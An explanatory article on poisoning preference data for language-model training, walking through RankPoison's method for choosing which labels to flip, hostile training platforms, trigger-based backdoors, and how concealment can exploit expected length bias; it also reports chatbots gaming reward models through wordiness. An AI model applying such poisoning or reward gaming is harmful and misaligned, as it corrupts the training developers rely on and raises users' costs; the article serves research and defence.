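# Poisoned preference data that makes language models wordier or less helpful

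## How preference data becomes a reward, and who can alter it

Companies train chatbots partly on records of human choices. A person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and training then makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers like the ones people preferred. Preference poisoning means altering these records so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. In some attacks, a secret phrase makes the chatbot help with crimes. An attacker can also make a chatbot wordier, and so more expensive to run, or somewhat less helpful, while it still seems to work.

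Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, asked two versions of one language model how to make a bomb at home. The version trained on clean data refused in 46 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes). The other version, trained on preference data they had tampered with using a method they call RankPoison, refused in 127. The longer refusal adds that owning the materials and explaining the method are both illegal, and that the reader's reputation may suffer. Both answers are safe, so a test for harmful answers would pass both, but the longer one takes nearly three times as much computation to generate.

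### From a choice to a score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. To write an answer, it draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so every extra token takes another round of computation.

Training begins with a vast body of text, after which the model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Writing $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, they adjust the model to make

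$$-\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

as small as possible on average over the examples. The quantity shrinks as the probability grows, so the model comes to imitate the examples. It gets answers to copy this way, but none to avoid.

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one, and both may be wrong. Checking the facts in the chosen answer is therefore not enough to tell an honest label from a dishonest one.

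From many such pairs developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score $r(x, y)$. To connect scores with choices they use a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

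Only the gap between the scores counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The simplest way to corrupt the process is a label flip, which swaps the "chosen" and "rejected" labels and leaves both texts unchanged. Suppose a reward model already scores the better answer 2 points higher. The loss on that pair is about 0.13 with the correct label and about 2.13 with the flipped one. The flip also makes the gradient on the scores more than seven times as large and reverses its direction. A false label therefore has more effect on a clear case than on a close one, but its higher loss also makes it much easier to find.

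### From the score to the chatbot

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that it scores better. The usual algorithm in the poisoning literature is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, and the quantity it maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

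The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the fine-tuned model from which it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers need the penalty because a reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and without the penalty the chatbot can drift away from such text or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty also limits how far a corrupted reward can move the chatbot, but it limits the effect of an uncorrupted reward just as much and does not directly measure length or helpfulness.

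The labels reach the chatbot here only through the scores. Rafailov and colleagues removed that intermediate step. For any given reward, the objective above has an exact best solution, and they turned the solution round to express the reward through the chatbot's own probabilities. An awkward normalising term remains, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels when one subtracts. The result is direct preference optimization (DPO), with the loss

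$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward model's loss with a ratio of probabilities in place of the score. Minimising it makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with the starting model, and the effect is strongest where the chatbot ranks the pair in the wrong order. A flipped label therefore trains the chatbot directly to favour the answer that the annotator turned down.

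Lambert describes preference training as one part of how developers now finish a model, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. When a program checks the answer, there is no preference label for an attacker to flip. But Lambert also describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style, and wordiness is part of style.

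### Who can alter the pairs

Developers buy preference data from specialist vendors, hire annotators, collect votes from users, download public datasets and have other language models judge responses. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) observe in *POISONBENCH* that a model's owner usually lacks a full record of where its preference pairs came from.

An annotator has little power, since he or she can choose between two answers but cannot write either one. Wang and colleagues argue that even hired professionals may have reasons to misreport their preferences. They cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which roughly implies that under almost any voting rule, a voter can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. A flipped label adds no strange text to the data and can pass for an honest mistake. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) attributes ordinary label noise to hard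 comparisons, scarce expertise and differences between annotators, whereas an attacker selects which labels to change. Selected flips add up, while ordinary noise partly cancels out. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes another practical advantage for the attacker, who does not need to add many new pairs.

RankPoison would be hard for a lone annotator to carry out, because it searches the whole dataset for the best labels to flip, and one annotator normally sees only their own share. Wang and colleagues list this search of the whole dataset among the method's limitations. An employee of the vendor, or whoever stores the finished data, is a more likely attacker.

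Someone who contributes to a public dataset can insert new pairs and write both answers. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues added 2,000 such pairs to HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations from the AI company Anthropic, so that 4.6% of the preference pairs were poisoned. Their second dataset took its labels from the up- and down-votes of an online community, so anyone who votes there is an annotator. Inserting pairs lets the attacker choose how starkly the two answers differ, but it also adds text that someone may read.

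Anyone who holds the data before it reaches the developer, such as a vendor, can rewrite existing answers. Fu and colleagues had a language model insert a brand name such as Tesla into chosen answers while changing them as little as possible. An attacker who wanted longer responses could pad the chosen answers instead. In another attack, Fu and colleagues swapped the labels and added a phrase to the prompt, which also requires permission to edit the text.

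Ordinary users can do none of this, but they may still be able to poison the data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who can only type prompts and vote on the replies. The user tells the chatbot to flip a coin and give one of two answers, then votes up the false one whenever it appears. If the company trains on such votes, its training data will include a poisoned answer that the chatbot in effect wrote itself.

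Several of these people may work on the same model. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tampered with both the example answers and the preference pairs to make a model comply with harmful requests. When they poisoned only the examples, training on clean preference data suppressed the effect. When they flipped only the labels used to train the reward model, PPO produced almost no effect. Poisoning both brought out the harmful behaviour, so a developer who tested each dataset separately would have judged both safe.

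### A hostile training platform

The operator of the training software can alter anything the customer uploads. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, built an attack that uses this access. Many teams use ready-made tools for RLHF, and one open-source library, TRL, had passed eight million downloads by the time of the paper. The attacker's platform includes a classifier, a small model that picks out texts on a topic the attacker chooses. When a customer's data contain such texts, the platform flips the labels on some or all of those pairs, trains the reward model on the altered data and fine-tunes the customer's chatbot with PPO. Other customers get normal service, so the platform looks sound to most people who try it.

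Entezami and Naseh imagined a customer who wants less hate speech. They took 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF, a quarter of which their classifier flagged as containing hate speech, and flipped 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the labels in that quarter. A reward model based on DistilBERT, a small language model, ranked 65.7% of test pairs correctly after clean training and 59.1% after training with every targeted label flipped. The accuracy of one based on GPT-2 fell only from 66.7% to 63.4%. A customer who saw only the 63.4% figure would have little reason to suspect poisoning, since the GPT-2 model got a third of the pairs wrong even after clean training.

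They then used these reward models to fine-tune three sizes of GPT-2, and scored the chatbots' answers with the clean reward model. Flipping a quarter of the targeted labels, about 6% of all pairs, already shifted the scores noticeably. Flipping all of them tended to lower the scores, though the shift differed between model sizes.

The experiment is small. Every model had fewer than a billion parameters, no human judges rated the answers, and a dataset with a quarter of its pairs on the attacker's topic is an easy target. It is more persuasive as evidence that a platform with access to the data can corrupt the reward model even when every annotator is honest and the customer's own copy of the data is clean. The method also doesn't depend on hate speech, although the experiment covered only that task. A platform could find pairs whose rejected answer is the longer one by counting tokens, without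 a classifier.

### Longer answers and worse answers

Length inflation is an increase in answer length without a matching gain in usefulness. Quality degradation is a fall in helpfulness, accuracy or instruction-following compared with the same model trained on clean data. The bomb question shows length inflation without quality degradation, since the 127-token refusal is no less safe than the 46-token one. A reader in a hurry might reasonably call the longer refusal worse, but it contains everything in the shorter one. Extra length can also be useful. Lambert compares a one-sentence reply about sleeping better with a long, structured one, and many people would choose the second.

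Quality can also fall when answers stay the same length or get shorter. A chatbot that says Bill Clinton, rather than George W. Bush, was president of the United States in 2006 has given a useless answer of about the same length. Lambert gives two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. The first tells the person to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The second, about twice as long, suggests doing a single practice run and choosing one or two points for the audience to remember. An attacker who marked the first reply as the chosen one, in enough pairs like this, would push the chatbot towards shorter, less helpful answers. A developer who tracked only length would mistake this for an improvement.

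Either aim can apply to every prompt or only to some. An untriggered attack changes the chatbot's behaviour generally, which does the most damage but also moves the averages that a developer is likely to check. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when its trigger, a particular word or phrase, is in the prompt. Sanderson and colleagues used the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games." Few people will type that by accident, so it suits an attacker who plans to type it himself, but not one who wants to run up a company's costs. Wang and colleagues chose questions beginning with "How", which users ask often. Because this trigger is already in the prompts, an annotator can plant the backdoor by flipping labels only on "How" questions, without editing any text.

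### Who pays

Wang and colleagues chose length as their target because providers of commercial language models commonly charge by the token, and they expect both users and providers to bear the cost. Who bears more of it depends on the contract. Under per-token pricing, the customer pays for the extra text. The provider has to do more computing but bills for it, and may take in more money until customers notice. Under a flat subscription, the provider bears the cost because the monthly fee stays the same however many tokens the chatbot produces. A business that buys tokens from a model company and sells its own chatbot for a flat fee has to pay for the extra length and cannot pass the cost on.

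Worse answers hurt users under any contract, and they hurt the provider later if users leave. On a hostile training platform, the first victim is the customer who uploaded unpoisoned data and got back a chatbot trained on different data.

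## Why reward models favour length, and how changed labels shift that preference

Length bias is the tendency of a reward model or judge to score longer answers higher when they are no better. It can develop without an attacker, usually from a modest imbalance in the preference pairs. Careful answers often take more words than careless ones, and many raters tend to prefer longer answers anyway, so the longer answer wins somewhat more than half the time. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to use whatever separates chosen answers from rejected ones. Length is easier to detect than accuracy, which depends on facts about the world, so the model rewards length itself, even where the extra words add nothing.

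Training the chatbot on these scores then enlarges the effect. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call traits such as wordiness "survivor features" because they survive when developers combine many human standards into one score. They argue that optimization shifts towards these traits because a chatbot can produce them more easily than better reasoning. Early in training, a higher score usually means a better answer, but once the chatbot's answers have moved away from the reward model's training data, surface traits dominate the score.

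### How much of the reward was length in 2023

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traces the preference for length from the labels to the finished chatbot on three datasets. WebGPT contains questions that call for long answers, with labels from human annotators. Stack contains technical questions from the StackExchange websites, with labels derived from upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the prompt for the rejected one also told the model to be unhelpful, or something similar. The reward models and chatbots all started from LLaMA-7B, a small open language model, and the chatbots were then trained with PPO.

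| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs whose chosen answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Test pairs the reward model ranks correctly | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

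Always picking the longer answer would be right on 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, and the trained reward model did only about six percentage points better. The correlations are calculated across eight answers to the same prompt, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after PPO within each band. On WebGPT the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, a ratio of 2%. That figure is uncertain because PPO lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few bands held answers from both before and after. A run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, gave 15%. The gain on Stack depended less on length, perhaps because its answers were already near the maximum length.

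Next they dropped the reward model altogether and rewarded length alone. For an answer $y$ and a target length $L$, the score was

$$1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

which peaks when the answer reaches the target and falls away on either side. A panel of simulated annotators built from OpenAI models preferred the resulting chatbots to the starting models in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Chatbots trained with the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. By this measure, a reward model that had learned from thousands of human choices was worth about as much as a formula that counts tokens.

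A preference for length among the panel could explain only part of the result. Singhal and colleagues also sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the chatbot trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. (On Stack the longest of eight won 57%, so the panel's preference may have mattered more there.) They suspect that the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive padding is improbable under the starting model, so the penalty discourages it and leaves fuller description as the way to gain length. When they removed the penalty, the chatbot's WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens and its win rate fell to 53%.

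A push towards length can therefore make answers better for a while. One WebGPT question asks which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO with the learned reward model, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but then spent more than a hundred words on the other options. An attacker's push towards length could similarly make answers both more accurate and more padded, and a developer who looked only at win rates might welcome the change.

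The imbalance in the labels does not fully explain how strongly the reward models favoured length, because WebGPT has the smallest imbalance of the three datasets but the highest correlation. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes through the data and recorded the score gap between the chosen and the rejected answer in every pair. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the reward models learned little from most pairs. When a reward model scored one answer far above the other, the higher-scored answer was usually the longer one, whether or not the annotator had preferred it. Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models may rely too heavily on a small set of easy pairs in which length predicts the preferred answer.

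They also tried balancing the data by discarding pairs until, for every length difference, the chosen answer was the shorter one as often as the longer one. The correlation nearly disappeared on Stack (−0.09) and turned slightly negative on WebGPT (−0.13), but only fell to 0.62 on RLCD. The WebGPT reward model had relied mostly on length, so its accuracy on test pairs fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

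DPO also lengthened the average answer, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

### Reward models that penalise length

Developers have since curated their preference data to remove the bias towards wordy answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models to see how much of that bias remained. The oldest is a 2023 model from the OpenAssistant project, built on the small language model DeBERTa. Of the four newer models, three belong to the Skywork family and one comes from the Allen Institute for AI. One of the Skywork models led RewardBench2, a public benchmark for reward models, when the paper appeared.

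A correlation between length and score does not prove length bias, since longer answers may be better. Fein and colleagues therefore held correctness fixed. They had a language model attempt each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems 100 times, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions to be much wordier, averaging 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the wordier version.

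| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Wordy correct solution wins | Wordy correct solution wins, length direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The DeBERTa reward model favours length and cannot tell correct mathematical solutions from wrong ones. It picks the correct solution half the time when the lengths are similar, and 83.7% of the time when the correct one is much longer. The four newer models penalise length instead. The Allen Institute's model ranks a wrong solution above a correct one in 44% of cases when the correct one is wordy. The penalty is a fault because it leads to wrong choices, whereas preferring the shorter of two correct solutions would be reasonable.

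The last column shows what happened when Fein and colleagues removed information about length from inside the reward models. A reward model first turns an answer into a long list of numbers, a vector $h$, and then computes the score from that vector. They averaged the vectors of the wordy correct solutions, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and scaled the difference to length one. The result, $p$, is a direction that stands for wordiness. For every new answer they subtracted the part of $h$ that lies along it:

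$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

After Fein and colleagues removed the part that encodes length, the DeBERTa model did no better than chance on wordy solutions either. The newer models became more accurate on wordy solutions, although the gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant, and their accuracy on concise ones changed by less than a point. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The edit works because these models store most of their information about length in a single direction. In the Allen Institute's model, a simple classifier could separate wordy from concise solutions almost perfectly before the edit, and hardly better than chance afterwards. The smallest Skywork model retained more of this information.

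The experiment covers only mathematics, and a rewrite that adds explanation at every step can also change the style or introduce mistakes. On the wider range of prompts in RewardBench2, all five models still tend to give longer answers higher scores, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer ones and 0.61 for DeBERTa. Much of that probably reflects differences between prompts, since some questions call for longer answers than others. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same everyday prompt, the newer models' correlations lay between −0.06 and 0.13. Comparisons within a prompt are closer to what matters in training, because the chatbot can change only its answer.

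Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PiKa*, also found a mild effect. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write five answers to each of 5,000 difficult prompts, and scored the answers with a reward model, by default Skywork-Llama-8B. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, which means that length accounts for about a tenth of the variation in score. The top-scoring answers were on average only 7.5% longer than the lowest-scoring ones, and Yin and colleagues conclude that length was not the main influence on the scores.

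The *PiKa* figures are good evidence against applying the WebGPT result to current reward models, but they do not show that the preference for length has gone. The longest of the five answers scored highest for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The candidates all came from one model and averaged about 1,300 tokens, so they may not have differed enough in length to reveal a strong preference. Even a slight preference can carry over to other models, because Yin and colleagues train chatbots with DPO using the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

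### Data that favour short answers

Safety data can instead teach a reward model to favour shorter answers, because a short refusal is rarely harmful, while a long answer to a dangerous question has more room for harmful content. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, and PPO with that reward model did not lengthen the answers. The outputs did eventually start to look strange, so harmlessness data also have surface traits that a chatbot can exploit.

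Many helpfulness datasets favour longer answers, as do the reward models that developers trained on them around 2023, but not all reward models do. When someone flips labels to make a chatbot wordier, the clean data may already favour longer answers, or they may favour shorter ones, in which case the flipped labels must first overcome that preference.

### A toy example

A toy example shows how far a small number of flips can move a chatbot. Suppose that every preference pair contains one long answer and one short one, and that the reward model can see only which is which. It gives the long answer a score of $w$ and the short one a score of 0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted probability that the long answer wins is $\sigma(w)$. If the long answer actually wins in a share $p$ of the pairs, the average loss is

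$$-p\log\sigma(w) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-w)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(w) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(w) = p$, which gives

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the data favour brevity, and the long answer wins only 42% of the pairs. The reward model then learns $w = \ln(0.42/0.58) = -0.32$. An attacker flips the labels on 5% of all pairs, choosing only pairs that the short answer had won, which changes about one in twelve of the short answer's wins. The long answer's share rises to 47%, and $w$ rises to −0.12.

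Each flip counts twice, because it takes a win from the short answer and gives one to the long answer. Deleting the same pairs would have moved $w$ only to −0.23. Careless annotators who mislabelled 5% of the pairs at random would have raised the long answer's share of wins only to 42.8%.

The next step is from the reward model to the chatbot. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the standard formula for the chatbot that best satisfies the RLHF objective. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With only two answers, the odds of the long one are

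$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{long})}{\pi^*(\text{short})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{long})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{short})}\; e^{w/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, raising $w$ from −0.32 to −0.12 multiplies these odds by about 7.6. If the starting model writes long and short answers equally often, long answers fall to 3.8% of the total after training on clean data and to 23% after training on the poisoned data.

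The effect is this large because $\beta$ is small. Substituting the formula for $w$ into $e^{w/\beta}$ gives $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$, so training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the annotators' odds to the tenth power. With $\beta = 1$ and the same starting model, the chatbot would reproduce the annotators' proportions. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying all the scores by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that constant, so two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different chatbots.

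The same attack has a different result when the data already favour length. Suppose the long answer wins 60% of pairs at first, and flipping 5% of all pairs raises this to 65%.

| | 42%, clean | 47%, poisoned | 60%, clean | 65%, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score $w$ of the long answer | −0.32 | −0.12 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Chatbot's share of long answers, $\beta = 1$ | 42% | 47% | 60% | 65% |
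| Chatbot's share of long answers, $\beta = 0.1$ | 3.8% | 23.1% | 98.3% | 99.8% |

From the 60% start, the attack multiplies the odds of the long answer by about 8.5, slightly more than before. But ordinary training already makes the clean chatbot give the long answer 98.3% of the time, so the attack adds only 1.5 percentage points.

When the starting figure is 42%, the attack has a much larger effect but is easy to miss. Half of the starting model's answers are long, and after poisoned training fewer than a quarter are. A developer who compared the chatbot before and after training would see its answers get shorter, as expected from data that favour brevity. The developer would have to compare it with a chatbot trained on clean data to see that the answers should have become even shorter.

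Unlike the toy model, real reward models respond to many features at once, and some of these correlate with length, so the share of comparisons that longer answers win does not alone determine how strongly a reward model favours length. The toy model predicts no preference when long and short answers win equally often, yet on RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62 after balancing. The toy model also ignores how much the answers differ in length. Flipping the label on a pair that differs by 300 tokens gives much stronger evidence about length than flipping one that differs by five, and an attacker can choose to flip the pairs with wide gaps.

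Training also stops before the chatbot reaches the optimum. Singhal and colleagues ran PPO for only 150 to 200 steps, and in a run that short the odds would probably change by less than the formula predicts. Their results only partly match the toy example on the effect of $\beta$. Tripling the weight of the KL penalty from 0.04 to 0.12 cut the average WebGPT answer after PPO from 230 tokens to 120, but hardly changed the average on Stack (257 to 250) or RLCD (94 to 97).

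A real chatbot writes its own answers instead of choosing between two fixed ones, and it can make them longer up to the maximum the developer sets. The 98.3% figure is already near the ceiling of a two-answer test, so the test may understate the effect of attacks on data that already favours long answers.

### Does a poison exploit an existing length bias?

Length poisoning might work because reward models already favour long answers. The poison could amplify that bias, cancel a bias towards short answers, or go unnoticed because developers expect some bias towards length.

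In the toy model, an existing preference for length does little to help an attacker exploit it in the usual sense of amplifying it. The same 5% of flips raises $w$ by 0.21 from the 60% start and by 0.20 from the 42% start. The attacker also has fewer labels to flip when the long answer already wins most pairs, because a label can be flipped towards length only where the short answer won.

A reward model's existing bias towards length helps conceal flipped labels, which would otherwise stand out by their high loss. If the clean model gives the longer answer a 60% chance of winning, a pair that the short answer won has a loss of 0.92, and flipping its label towards length lowers the loss to 0.51. A developer who searched for mislabelled pairs by looking for high losses would then find clean labels before poisoned ones. If the clean model gives the longer answer a 42% chance, the flip raises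 the loss from 0.54 to 0.87, and the same search would work better.

Flipped labels that reward length can cancel a bias towards short answers, so the attack doesn't need an existing preference for length. It could work this way on current reward models that penalise wordiness, and the result can even look like an improvement. The Allen Institute's reward model was 25 points less accurate when the correct solution was wordy, and the flipped labels might narrow that gap. A developer who used the test from Fein and colleagues could then mistake the poisoned reward model for the less biased one. Distinguishing cancelling from amplifying requires knowing the reward model's preference before the attack, which the RankPoison experiments measured.

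None of these studies involved an attacker, so they cannot show whether poisoning does more damage where the length bias is already strong. A researcher could test this by resampling one dataset so that the longer answer wins 42%, 50% or 60% of the pairs, flipping the same number of labels in each version, and comparing the lengths of the resulting chatbots' answers. The existing evidence better supports the narrower claim that reward models easily learn to prefer either longer or shorter answers. WebGPT's reward model learned a strong preference for long answers from a small imbalance, and the newer models learned a penalty for length from data curated to remove that preference. An attacker who flips labels according to length is using a feature that the reward model will readily learn, whichever length it preferred before.

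An attack that hides behind an expected bias depends more on what developers believe than on what the reward model prefers. Singhal and colleagues observe that earlier researchers had noticed answers growing after RLHF and had mostly dismissed it as a side effect of PPO. A developer with that expectation would see no reason to investigate if the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. This cover is weaker now that developers train against length bias and use evaluations that adjust for length. However, Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty shortened a chatbot's answers but also made it overconfident. An attacker's best cover may be a dataset with a known reason for longer answers, such as a new batch of expert explanations. A developer would then expect the average to rise and would have no clean baseline to compare it with.

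## RankPoison: longer answers from flipped labels

RankPoison is the founding experiment on making a chatbot wordier by flipping preference labels. Wang and colleagues released it in 2023 and published the peer-reviewed version at a computational linguistics conference in 2024. Its models are old and small by current standards. Most runs used LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in early 2023, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters.

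### Choosing which labels to flip

RankPoison selects the labels to flip in three steps.

RankPoison first keeps only the pairs whose rejected answer is longer than the chosen one. Flipping the label on such a pair makes the longer answer the preferred one, while flipping any other pair would favor the shorter answer or, if both are the same length, favor neither length.

Next comes a quality filter, for which the attacker needs a reward model $R$ trained on the clean data. For each remaining pair the attacker computes

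$$\mathrm{QFS}(x, y_w, y_l) = \big|R(x,y_l) - R(x,y_w)\big|$$

and keeps the pairs with the lowest values, up to 25% of all training pairs. This gap is exactly the amount by which a flip changes the pair's loss. With a gap of 0.1, for example, a flip raises the loss only from 0.64 to 0.74.

The filter is meant to hide the attack. Wang and colleagues wanted the chatbot to keep refusing dangerous requests, so they avoided flipping pairs in which one answer is plainly safer than the other. But the filter relies on the clean reward model, which scores the safer answer higher in only about 70% of test pairs, so some of the pairs it scores almost equally must be easy for a person to judge. The filter also discards pairs in which the clean model already scores the longer, rejected answer much higher, although flipping those would lower the loss.

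Finally, the attacker ranks the surviving pairs by how much longer the rejected answer is,

$$\mathrm{MDS}(x, y_w, y_l) = \mathrm{len}(y_l) - \mathrm{len}(y_w)$$

and flips the labels at the top of the list until 5% of all training pairs have changed. Wang and colleagues took the idea from a technical report on PPO, which had found that reward models rank answers more accurately when the two differ more. Wide gaps also make a flip easier to notice, since a reviewer who sees a rambling answer marked as the better one may wonder why.

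### What the flips did

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 52,000 example answers and then trained it with PPO. Their preference data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 answer pairs with separate labels for which answer is more helpful and which is less harmful. They used only the harmlessness labels. Flipping 5% of these changes about 16,500 labels.

The RankPoison paper compares its attack with Random Flip, which flips 5% of the labels at random among pairs whose rejected answer is longer. Random Flip is RankPoison without the quality filter and the ranking by length. Every flip rewards a longer answer, so despite its name, the attack does not imitate careless annotators.

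They measured harm by running each chatbot answer through BeaverDam-7B, a moderation model that estimates the probability of harm in 14 categories. They counted an answer as harmful if any probability was above 0.5.

| | Clean labels | Random Flip | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs where the reward model scores the longer answer higher | 41.52% | 46.06% | 50.17% |
| Test pairs where it scores the safer answer higher | 69.92% | 69.86% | 68.95% |
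| Average chatbot answer, in tokens | 63.10 | 73.51 | 85.63 |
| Answers longer than the clean chatbot's | – | 57.09% | 73.10% |
| Average score from the clean reward model | 2.54 | 2.26 | 2.69 |
| Harmful answers | 7.41% | 13.65% | 9.90% |

The average answer grew by 36%, compared with 16% under Random Flip. Answers also grew without greedy decoding, in which the chatbot always takes the most probable next token. When Wang and colleagues instead sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities, the average length rose from 72.88 to 97.30.

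In the first row of the table, the clean reward model scored the longer answer higher in only 41.52% of test pairs, as one might expect from harmlessness labels. The poisoned model did so in 50.17%. By this count, RankPoison removed the preference for shorter answers without creating one for longer answers.

Wang and colleagues compare the poisoned chatbot with one trained on clean labels, but they don't give the average answer length of the fine-tuned model from which both started. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether PPO made the poisoned chatbot wordier or just didn't make it terser. Either way, the customer's bill is higher than it would have been with clean labels.

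In another of their examples, the extra tokens are closer to padding than to added detail. When asked how to hotwire a car, the clean chatbot used 88 tokens to refuse, explain what hotwiring is and suggest a towing service. The poisoned chatbot used 136 tokens. It dropped the explanation, made the same suggestion, and told the user in three separate statements that hotwiring a car, tampering with its security and stealing it are against the law.

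Wang and colleagues describe the safety results as slightly worse. That is fair for the reward model, whose accuracy fell by one percentage point, but harmful answers rose by a third, from about 74 per thousand to 99. The average score from the clean reward model also rose, so a higher average score does not rule out an increase in harmful answers.

Random Flip nearly doubled the share of harmful answers while lowering the reward model's accuracy by only 0.06 points. This made the more harmful attack harder to detect from the reward model alone. Wang and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation and leave open whether a more accurate reward model reliably produces a safer chatbot.

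### What each part contributes

They also trained versions of the attack with one component changed, and one version in which the developer tries to defend the data.

| | Longer answer scores higher | Safer answer scores higher | Average answer, in tokens | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankPoison | 50.17% | 68.95% | 85.63 | 9.90% |
| Without the quality filter | 51.67% | 65.76% | 116.12 | 16.67% |
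| Filter based on BeaverDam-7B | 51.47% | 65.40% | 90.76 | 8.31% |
| After the developer removes high-loss pairs | 49.45% | 69.93% | 76.83 | 11.96% |

Without the quality filter, the attacker can flip the labels on the pairs with the largest length gaps in the whole dataset. The average answer then reached 116.12 tokens, 84% longer than the clean chatbot's, but one answer in six was harmful. With the filter, the attacker loses more than half of the possible increase in length but gets a safer chatbot. An attacker who cared only about cost could leave the filter out, but the chatbot might then fail the developer's safety tests.

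An attacker may not have a reward model trained on clean data, so Wang and colleagues replaced it with BeaverDam-7B and used the difference between its harmfulness scores for the two answers. The attack worked slightly better, with longer answers and fewer harmful ones. The 8.31% harmfulness figure needs some caution because BeaverDam-7B also did the final grading, which may favor an attack that spares the pairs it scores far apart. The reward model's accuracy, which is measured without BeaverDam-7B, fell by four and a half points. Still, the experiment is good evidence that an attacker can use a public moderation model to choose which pairs to flip.

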